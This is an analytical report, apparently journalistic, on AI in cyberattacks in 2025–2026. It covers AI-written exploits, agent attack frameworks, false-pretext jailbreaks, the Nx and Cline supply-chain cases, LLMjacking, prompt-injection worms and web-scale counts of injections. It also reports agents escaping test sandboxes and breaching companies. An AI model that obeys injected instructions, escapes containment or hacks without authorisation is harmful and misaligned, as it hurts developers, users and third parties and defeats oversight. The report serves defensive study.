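The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 is a different kind of case because nobody observed an AI model being used. Criminals were planning to use the exploit against many victims at once. It was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular system administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid login. Google alerted the vendor and believes it may have stopped the attack before it began.

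Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred the use of AI from the script. The script had a tidy, textbook layout and many explanatory comments, one of which gave a nonexistent severity score. The analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. They did not think the model was Gemini.

This is better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw. If a person had discovered the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, the script would look much the same. Google also points to the kind of flaw, an exception the developer had written into the program that contradicted its own security check. Standard testing tools look for crashes and mishandled input, so they would have missed it. A language model can compare what the code does with what the developer apparently meant it to do. That makes discovery by AI plausible, though human researchers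 find flaws of this kind too.

Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that for every zero-day his group can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He may well be right, since an attacker can quickly delete the code comments that reveal AI use. This also means nobody can use those comments to estimate how many such zero-days exist.

State-backed groups were using models to search for flaws on a larger scale. APT45, which Google links to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts thought managing such a large stock of exploits would be impractical without AI.

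### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The next case involved no new flaw. It happened in the second quarter of 2026, and Google reported it on 8 September. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker then set up a group of agents there using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, with playbooks prepared in advance.

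The agents planned, built and ran a campaign that collected thousands of logins belonging to third parties in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that, without an operator, they managed the scanning for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as these came up, and switched between internet addresses. The traffic looked legitimate to the systems it reached because it came from the victim's own cloud.

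Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, reconstructed the campaign from the break-in. The techniques were familiar, but CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers thought the operation's speed and independence were what mattered. The operation took six hours, so a security team that reviews its alerts each morning could arrive after it had finished.

Google's analysts had also found an open server with a system called Recon, which attackers used to sort and test more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. But the analysts said in September that they had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets. A China-linked espionage group had used Gemini to design an agent to carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, but the group never got past trying to build it.

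### exploit_agent

Ten weeks later, Google reported an operation that ran another part of the process without people. It relied on patches, which are updates that fix software flaws. When a vendor publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong. In a post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug". A flaw that already has a patch is called an n-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

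This comparison used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A 2020 Mandiant analysis found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days. The delay gave organisations time to install updates.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that links several agents to both commercial and locally run models. It automatically compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. Google's analysts found the system on a server that the attackers had left exposed. The server also contained data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells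 that rival attackers had installed.

People had built the system and given it access to the models. They wrote their comments in Russian, and in one they described the access keys as for an exploit_agent "pilot". The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes this as an attack in which AI handled every stage. Markovic describes it more narrowly, as an operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. The narrower description is safer because the files on the server show that the attackers had an automated pipeline and stolen data, but are weaker evidence that the pipeline carried out any particular theft from start to finish on its own. exploit_agent also works only after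 the vendor has found and fixed the flaw, so it isn't the autonomous zero-day system that Google said in September it had not yet seen. That difference hardly matters to an organisation that takes a month to install updates.

Most attackers don't need to build anything like this, because security professionals publish free agent frameworks for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. The frameworks work just as well without permission. Markovic says attackers now use several of them, including CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, CAIRN and HexStrike AI. These frameworks can find and exploit simple flaws, and they change tactics depending on how the target responds. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about another framework, ARTEX, which attackers had been using since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other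 sectors.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how such tools work together. A group with suspected links to China used two of them, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike kept a running record of findings about the target and used it to choose the next scanning tool. Strix divided the work of finding and confirming flaws among several agents.

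### Noisy attacks and exploits that don't work

Google's analysts wrote in November that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, though Google expects them to become stealthier as the tools and models improve. For now, they are more useful to criminals who want to steal as many passwords as possible quickly than to attackers who want to stay unnoticed in a ministry's network for a year.

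Models also produce a lot of code that doesn't work. On 21 October 2026, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a language many websites run on. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and that most did nothing and were probably AI-generated. This limits what attackers can do, but it also takes up defenders' time, because somebody has to test each exploit to find out whether it works.

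Attackers can also reveal details of their operations when they ask a model for help. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the server it used to control its malware. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this helped Google disrupt the group's campaign more widely.

Much of the public evidence comes from mistakes like this one. The Iranian group pasted in its secrets, and the operators of exploit_agent and Recon left servers open. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in reports, so the known cases probably make AI-run attacks look clumsier than they are.

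### Did AI cause the rise in zero-days?

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. Otto compares this with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The timing is consistent with attackers using AI to find new flaws, but the count includes zero-days that people found as well as any that AI models found.

August may also have been an unusual month. Google's yearly totals were 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the number can change by a fifth from one year to the next. The comparison with "earlier in the year" is also less reliable than it looks, because the earlier figure may include August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives a monthly average of 11 for 2026, and its data run to the end of August. If that average includes August, there were about 88 zero-days in eight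 months, and the seven months before August averaged only about nine, so most of the increase would come from a single month. Still, 88 in eight months is nearly as many as in all of 2025, so the increase still needs explaining.

Google attributes the rise in attacks mainly to n-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), the report found that the number of exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, with zero-days accounting for about three of the additional seven or eight. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) quotes Google's conclusion that the cause was the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood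 of new zero-days". Google's analysts thought attackers might be using AI to study patches, as exploit_agent did. One such system can't explain a trend, but it shows that their explanation is realistic.

The totals also depend on who is counting. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its figures cover only the exploitation it tracks and may change as past incidents come to light. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, counted nearly 500 in the first six, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The number of reported flaws also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Because many more people and agents are examining software, some of the additional zero-days may come from attacks that would have gone unnoticed a year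 earlier.

VulnCheck's data show little sign of an AI-driven surge in zero-days before July. The share of exploited flaws on its list that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the usual rate. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concludes that, so far, frontier models are more likely to help defenders than attackers.

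The 1.3% figure is weak support for that conclusion. The 1,061 flaws include only those with a public record that credits AI, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to create one. The figure is therefore some evidence of how attackers treat flaws that researchers publish, but it reveals very little about flaws that attackers find for themselves.

AI can also lead to more attacks even when attackers don't use it. Hacktron's AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. AI has probably sped up the exploitation of n-days, but nobody has shown that it caused the jump in August.

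### Where attackers get their models

The easiest way to use a powerful model in an attack is to open an account and lie about the purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini declined to give details, but helped after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking competition. The attacker then began many requests with the same story. The Iranian group that revealed its server posed as a student with a final project.

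In May, Google's analysts called this sort of false identity "a simple form of prompt injection". This report calls it a jailbreak, though it exploits a similar weakness, since a chatbot cannot check whether someone who claims to be a student is one. Google points out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real competitor. Refusing all such questions would also deny help to people learning to defend systems.

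Attackers who don't want an account in their own name can now buy anonymous access to premium models from professional services, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. These services register accounts automatically, use up the free trials and move on to new accounts, so closing one account does little to stop them. Some sellers claim to have their own model, but Google found in February 2026 that one such model, Xanthorox, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Attackers also steal access that others have paid for, which is probably how the malware PROMPTSTEAL reached its model.

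The remaining option is to run an open-weight model. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a China-linked group, which Google calls UNC6508, is suspected of doing so inside cloud accounts it had broken into. The victim supplies the computers, and no AI company can see the prompts or close the account. The operators of exploit_agent used commercial models alongside local ones, which suggests they still found the commercial models worth the risk of exposure. If more attackers host their own models, reports like Anthropic's on the Claude Code campaign will cover a smaller share of AI-run attacks, and investigators will have to rely more on evidence from break-ins and forgotten servers.

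### The Hugging Face breach

Someone intended each of the attacks above, but in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user telling it to. The Next Web reported OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems, and had breached Hugging Face. Otto notes that the activity did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

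Some of the agent's actions would look the same in a log as those of a criminal's agent, and Hugging Face was still breached. But nobody had used a false pretext that the model could have detected, and there was no suspicious customer to ban. Preventing a repeat depends on how well the company running the test contains and monitors the agent. OpenAI is not the only developer with this problem. The news site The Record reported in September that Google had acknowledged that Gemini breached three companies during a security test.

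## How does a victim's own AI system become the attacker's tool?

An intruder in a company's network usually has to bring tools, find passwords and avoid doing anything that looks odd. An AI agent already running there can save the intruder most of this trouble. A programmer's coding assistant can read the programmer's files, and it often has the keys to the company's code and cloud accounts. The commands it runs for the intruder appear in the logs under the programmer's name, as its ordinary commands do. The company also pays for the model, which matters if an attack takes thousands of requests.

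Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relays a comparison between using a victim's AI agent and "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on the victim's computer. An agent is more flexible than most such programs because an attacker can give it a goal in plain English and let it work out the steps. It is also less reliable, since it may refuse or misunderstand.

Attackers can get this kind of control in several ways. Malware can send instructions to an assistant on a computer it has already infected, or an attacker can plant an injection where an automated agent will read it. Thieves can also use a victim's model to attack other people, and an injection can make one agent pass it on to the next. Some of these attacks don't involve prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped them. Press accounts still tend to call them all prompt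 injection.

### Malware that gives orders: Nx

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. Programmers get it from npm, a public registry of code packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx there, which stayed available for four hours. When a programmer installed one, a script collected access keys from the computer and published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

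The script also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, three AI assistants that programmers run from the command line. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks switched off and told the assistant to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then uploaded the files on the list.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, measured how well this worked. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz had data on over 1,000 of them. About half of the victims had at least one of the assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the assistant searched only the folder containing Nx and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI search produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases.

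The attackers changed the instructions twice during the attack. One version told the assistant that it was an authorised penetration tester, and Wiz found that this phrase led to refusals.

The files that the assistants picked out contained fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, so most of the leak came from the malware's ordinary code. The attackers then used stolen GitHub keys to make over 6,700 private repositories public. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* also concluded that the prompts were not very effective. The Nx attackers did use victims' own assistants against them, but the attack would have been almost as harmful without the assistants.

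The attackers broke into Nx through a shell injection, an older kind of flaw than prompt injection and similar to SQL injection, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025). One of Nx's automatic checks pasted the title of each pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) into a command. The attackers put commands in a title, and the server ran them. Prompt injection played no part in the break-in because no language model read the title.

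The malware was already running with the user's permissions, and it entered its instructions to the assistants where the user would have entered theirs. The instructions were not disguised as part of a web page or email and did not override an existing task, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense either. The penetration-testing story was an attempted jailbreak. The assistants that complied were still hijacked agents, but training them to distrust web pages and emails would not have helped, because the instructions seemed to come from the user.

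### One issue title and thousands of downloads: Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant developed on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a Claude-based agent to analyse new issues and write a first response. They allowed the agent to run commands on the server where it worked.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could use a single issue title to reach Cline's users through this agent. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains that the software pasted the title straight into the agent's prompt, so a title could tell the agent to install a helper package before it continued. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so the attacker's code would run without the model reading it. In Khan's test copy of the project, Claude installed the package every time.

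The agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no keys for publishing new versions. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same things repeatedly. The attacker's code could fill this cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which would make GitHub delete the genuine files. The code could then put altered files in their place.

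Every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, another job took files from the cache to build and publish a test version of Cline. This job had the publishing keys, so the altered files could steal them. The same keys could also publish the versions that ordinary users installed.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they hadn't asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms the prompt injection flaw and reports that the rest of the program was unchanged. Cline took about eight hours to replace the release. The company had recently celebrated five million installs, but the versions built into code editors were not affected.

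Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports this figure as roughly 4,000 developers' systems. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a package several times and automated servers download packages too.

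Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January and received no useful reply until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one working.

The attacker had probably been watching Khan's activity on GitHub before Khan published his post. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found an issue in the real project with an injection in its title, dated 28 January, 12 days before the post. The injection's wording resembled tests that Khan had run in his copy of the project, which was public at the time.

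The evidence that this injection led to the February release is strong but circumstantial, and nobody has published a record of the theft. Bargury recovered the issue from an archive, but not the scripts that the attacker's package would have run. Khan noticed that Cline's nightly job had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, in a way typical of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. On 10 February, someone wrote to him anonymously and claimed to have working keys.

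Bargury thinks the attacker was probably looking for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. The added program was harmless, and the same GitHub account tested a New Relic project that invited such attempts the day before the attack. The Cline attack is therefore good evidence that a prompt injection can reach a product's users, but weaker evidence that criminals are using this route.

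### More agents in build systems

In its post-mortem, Cline wrote that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Other companies, including some that make AI agents, had similar problems.

In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in Anthropic's GitHub component for running Claude, the one Cline's agent had used. According to The Next Web, one malicious GitHub issue could have compromised the component and, through it, every project that used it. In one version of the attack, the attacker edited a trusted user's issue after the job had started but before Claude read it, so the injected text appeared to come from that user.

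*GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a data-theft attack in which an issue in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's own workflow agent retrieve material from the organisation's private repositories. The agent then posted the material as a public comment, which the attacker could read without logging in. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use of this attack outside the researchers' demonstration.

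In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a route towards the release of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attack started with a prompt injection into the agent that labels issues in the Codex project, escaped that agent's sandbox, and then used cache poisoning, as the Cline attack had. This was also a demonstration, but it shows that attacks like the one on Cline's build system are not limited to small companies with careless settings.

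These three attacks all used prompt injection, but a malicious issue can also work without it. On 1 September 2026, someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public projects, most of them within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the commands hidden in these posts would run only if a project's automation pasted the text directly into a command, as Nx's automation had. The security company Radware found evidence that the hidden commands ran in two cases.

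This campaign looks much like the attack on Cline from the outside, because in both cases a stranger posts text and a server runs the stranger's code. The difference matters for the fix, because shell injection, like SQL injection, can be reliably prevented.

### Stolen access to models

Attackers who use somebody else's model, a practice known as LLMjacking, avoid paying for it and don't risk having their own account closed. Some organisations run models on their own servers, or send requests to commercial models through a gateway, and leave the server or gateway open to the internet. Techzine reported in January 2026 that attackers find such systems through public scanning services and try to exploit them within hours of their appearing in the scan results.

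In the summer of 2026, an agent built to work this way tried to use a Symantec honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and Symantec captured the agent's instructions. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions covered about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, stealing databases and collecting passwords. The agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

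In this arrangement, the attacker uses the stolen model only to decide what to do next. The attacker's own software carries out the tool calls against other victims. The model's owner loses money or computing time, but the attacker doesn't automatically gain access to the owner's files the way someone who takes over a coding assistant might.

The attackers sent their requests straight to the model rather than injecting them into an agent working for someone else. They used a jailbreak that presented password theft as ordinary development work.

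The captured instructions are good evidence of what the agent was designed to do, but not of what it achieved, because the honeypot did not run its tools. The honeypot recorded over 127,000 outside requests from everyone who contacted it, not just this agent.

Zenity Labs (2026) observed similar activity in March. One outsider checked which models a server offered and then sent it a set of hacking tools, but gave it no target. Another connected the Strix framework and assigned a target. A third pointed a Codex agent at a gateway that accepted a deliberately weak default key.

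Attackers can also steal the keys to commercial models. In late March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a program that many companies use as a gateway to models from several providers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP planted software that stole cloud and GitHub keys, and the compromise could also have exposed many keys to AI services. TeamPCP got in through tampered packages and malicious pull requests, and Google does not mention prompt injection.

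### Injections that copy themselves

A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another. According to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, the 1988 Morris worm infected about 10% of all connected computers within 24 hours. Researchers named a 2024 demonstration Morris II after it.

The Morris II worm used an injection that made a model repeat the injection in its output. An email assistant that reads a message containing the injection while preparing a reply copies it into the reply, and the recipient's assistant then does the same. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* reports that the worm could also collect phone numbers and credit card details and send spam. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes it as a laboratory demonstration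 by three Israeli researchers. According to IBM, they did not test it on a publicly available assistant.

The attacks in later demonstrations spread in other ways. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which an infected agent persuades another to save the injection in a file of standing instructions. The second agent's software loads this file at the start of every session, and the model treats it as authoritative. The newly infected agent then adds the injection to its messages in shared channels. If another agent refuses, the infected one can try again later with a different request.

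AgentWorm needs a conversation between agents, but the worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spreads through saved files. It moves between different agent products and needs no action by a person. The paper reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because an agent may pick up new instructions from a file it only reads. Security engineers usually worry more about what a program can change.

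A worm in ordinary office documents would probably spread more slowly, but many more people could encounter it. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes Håkon Måløy's attack on Microsoft Copilot for Word. Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background, which Copilot can read but people can't see. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. The worm spread further only if someone then used that file as a source.

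All of these worms spread in tests, and there appears to be no confirmed case of an injection spreading from agent to agent outside a test. The Cline attack reached far more machines than its author could have attacked individually, but npm distributed the altered program, and that program did not pass the injection on.

Getting an injection to copy itself once is much easier than getting it to spread widely. A worm grows only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. Suppose an infected assistant writes to ten people whose assistants could be infected. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, each infection causes half a new one on average, and the outbreak soon dies out. At 20%, each infection causes two more on average, and the number of new infections doubles with every round. A fairly small improvement in models' resistance could therefore stop a worm from spreading,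 while connecting more agents to one another could help it spread.

### Agents that attack other agents

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the build systems of public projects. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. On 1 March, Robinson warned maintainers in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026) that the campaign was stealing credentials.

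*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) examines the bot's attacks on seven projects. Only one attack used prompt injection. The others used known weaknesses in automated jobs, for example by hiding commands in a file name. Sharma's total for successful attacks varies between four and six, but the individual results show three confirmed successes, two likely ones and one partial success. In the worst case, the attacker stole a key to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The key was then used to make the project private and delete years of releases.

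The prompt injection targeted a project that used Claude to review pull requests. The attacker submitted a changed version of the file containing the project's instructions for Claude. The new version told Claude to deface the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the pull request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers. The attacker tried again with instructions that looked more like normal review guidelines, and Claude refused those too.

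The project's settings were also a defense, although Sharma calls Claude's detection "the only defense that held". They did not let Claude change files or save changes to the project, so most of the attack would have failed even if Claude had obeyed. They did let it comment on pull requests, so it could still have posted the false approval.

Claude Opus 4.5 had obeyed the injection every time in Khan's tests of the Cline flaw. Sonnet 4.6 may have refused partly because it was better trained, but the requests also differed. Installing a package is routine for a coding agent, while defacing a page or faking an approval is suspicious no matter who asks. Sonnet 4.6's two refusals were of fairly crude injections, so they are weak evidence of how it would have handled a plausible one.

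It is also unclear how much of the campaign an AI agent ran. The account's description of itself is not proof. The account attacked one project six times over 18 hours and refined its approach each time. An autonomous agent could have done this, but so could a person with some scripts. Even if the attacker was an agent, its attempt to take over another AI system failed.

In some real attacks, AI has been both the target and the tool. The Nx attackers used victims' assistants to search for files, and the prompt injection at Cline very probably gave attackers access to the project's releases through its own agent. Attackers have also built agents to run on other people's models, though Symantec's honeypot recorded only an attempt. There is no confirmed case of an attacker's agent taking over a victim's agent by prompt injection and using it to extend the attack. Nor is there one of an intruder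 using a company's internal models to search its files on a large scale, though Google's analysts said in May that attackers could do this.

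## How common is prompt injection in the wild?

Most of the injections described so far were demonstrations or single incidents, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent encounters one in ordinary use. Researchers have mostly tried to measure this by searching public web pages. They have found thousands of injections, but very few that look like serious attempts at theft.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

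*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) is the most thorough count so far. It covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), taken from about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages.

The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, many of them variations of an order to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so two reviewers went through the matches, treating near-identical ones as a group. They kept 12,075, or 43%.

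These injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across an injection about every three and a half years. Real browsing isn't random, though, and the rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest among sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. An attacker can also send an injection directly to the agent, as the stranger did by emailing the assistant.

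To find more examples, Khodayari and colleagues used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. These added 3,312 injections and 1,757 hosts, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. The search engines returned only matches, so their results can't give a rate, but they show that Common Crawl misses many servers that no other site links to.

A few people's choices account for much of the total. 54 templates, or patterns of wording, covered 95% of the injections. One template, which asks for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks the model to repeat a phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, with almost exactly one page on each. That looks more like the work of one owner or one piece of software than of a thousand people acting independently.

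### Who writes them, and why

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied for the sites to publish, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in user comments. User comments accounted for a larger share of hosts (81 of the 285, or 28%), because an operator can add an injection to every page with one setting, while a commenter usually reaches one page at a time.

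A website's operator can still attack visitors' agents, since some scammers run their own websites. The injections' aims are better evidence that most are not attacks on visitors. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by aim, and some had more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
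| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of the disruptive injections ask for gibberish, such as a string of random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class these injections as offensive, but they mainly target scrapers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. A site owner who spoils a scraper's output may well consider it self-defence. The injections that identify AI visitors are clearly defensive. For example, a form might include an instruction for any AI system filling it in to use a particular word, so the owner can spot automated replies.

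Of the 13 injections meant to steal data, nine were requests for a system prompt and four were requests for other secrets. These 13 injections were on ten pages, which would be fewer than one page in 100 million even if all ten had been in the Common Crawl sample. Another 157 injections, classified as disruption in the table, contained commands such as one to delete a database.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person reading the page. Most were in places browsers never display, such as HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. Others used tiny text or text the same colour as the background. Users therefore can't protect their agents by looking at a page first. Hiding an instruction isn't in itself a sign of bad intent, because a message meant for machines doesn't need to appear on the screen.

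The researchers also tested whether models would obey the injections. They took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Models complied in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among small models that read the page as plain text, a format that removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The overall rate slightly understates compliance, because about a quarter of the trials with the longest format ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model. The trials also involved only summaries, so they don't show what an agent with access to a mailbox would have done.

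Google reached a similar conclusion from its own scan of Common Crawl, also published in April. It searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI answers or keep AI systems away, and harmless advice on summarising a page. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few injections aimed at stealing data, but the example it published was a website author's experiment. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

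### Cases that look like crime

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the clearest attempt at fraud. In December 2025, the team had reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injections meant to get an AI ad checker to approve it. The scammers had clearly put some work into hiding them, using many different methods and labelling those methods in the code. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in use.

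The 12 other cases that Unit 42 describes vary widely in seriousness. One page promoted a site that impersonated a betting company, and two sites told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The list also includes a spa that wanted only positive reviews, a job seeker who wanted to be rated as extremely qualified, and a blog post that asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 grades each case by the harm it would do if it worked, so a single line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical, however unlikely an agent is to obey it.

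Unit 42 classified 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data. Only about 1% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected contained commands to do so. The two groups defined their categories differently and looked at different pages, since Unit 42 used data from its company's monitoring. Unit 42 also didn't publish a total, so 14.2% could mean a dozen pages or several thousand.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more examples, published by the security company Forcepoint. One asked AI assistants for a secret key, and another contained a command to delete what may have been a folder of backups. A third was one of the $5,000 PayPal requests that Unit 42 had already reported, so adding the two companies' lists would count it twice. Sewani considers the exact amount and payment link evidence that the request was meant for immediate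 use. It may have been, but neither company reports that any agent paid.

Repeated wording on different sites is weak evidence of an organised campaign, because people often copy jokes and bits of code from one another. Sewani argues that it suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation", but Khodayari and colleagues found the same kind of repetition in a far larger collection and saw no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

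Reports from the summer of 2026 describe more criminal interest. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. If such tools work, attackers will no longer need to know how to write a good injection. A tool in development is evidence of what criminals want to do, but we can't infer the number of victims from it.

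Legitimate businesses have gone further than most of the criminals in these reports. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. One click saved a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The user asked for a summary and got an assistant that would favour one company in later conversations. The companies weren't trying to break into anything, but a scammer could use the same method.

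### Percentages without a base

Google found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't publish the counts, and the percentage means little without them. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance. Chance would be unlikely to explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, but a single large site adding an injection to all its pages could.

The 32% increase could also come from a larger archive. Google says a monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages. If February's snapshot was a third larger than November's, it would contain about a third more injections even if they were no more common. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The increase is therefore a reason to repeat the scan, but only weak evidence of a trend.

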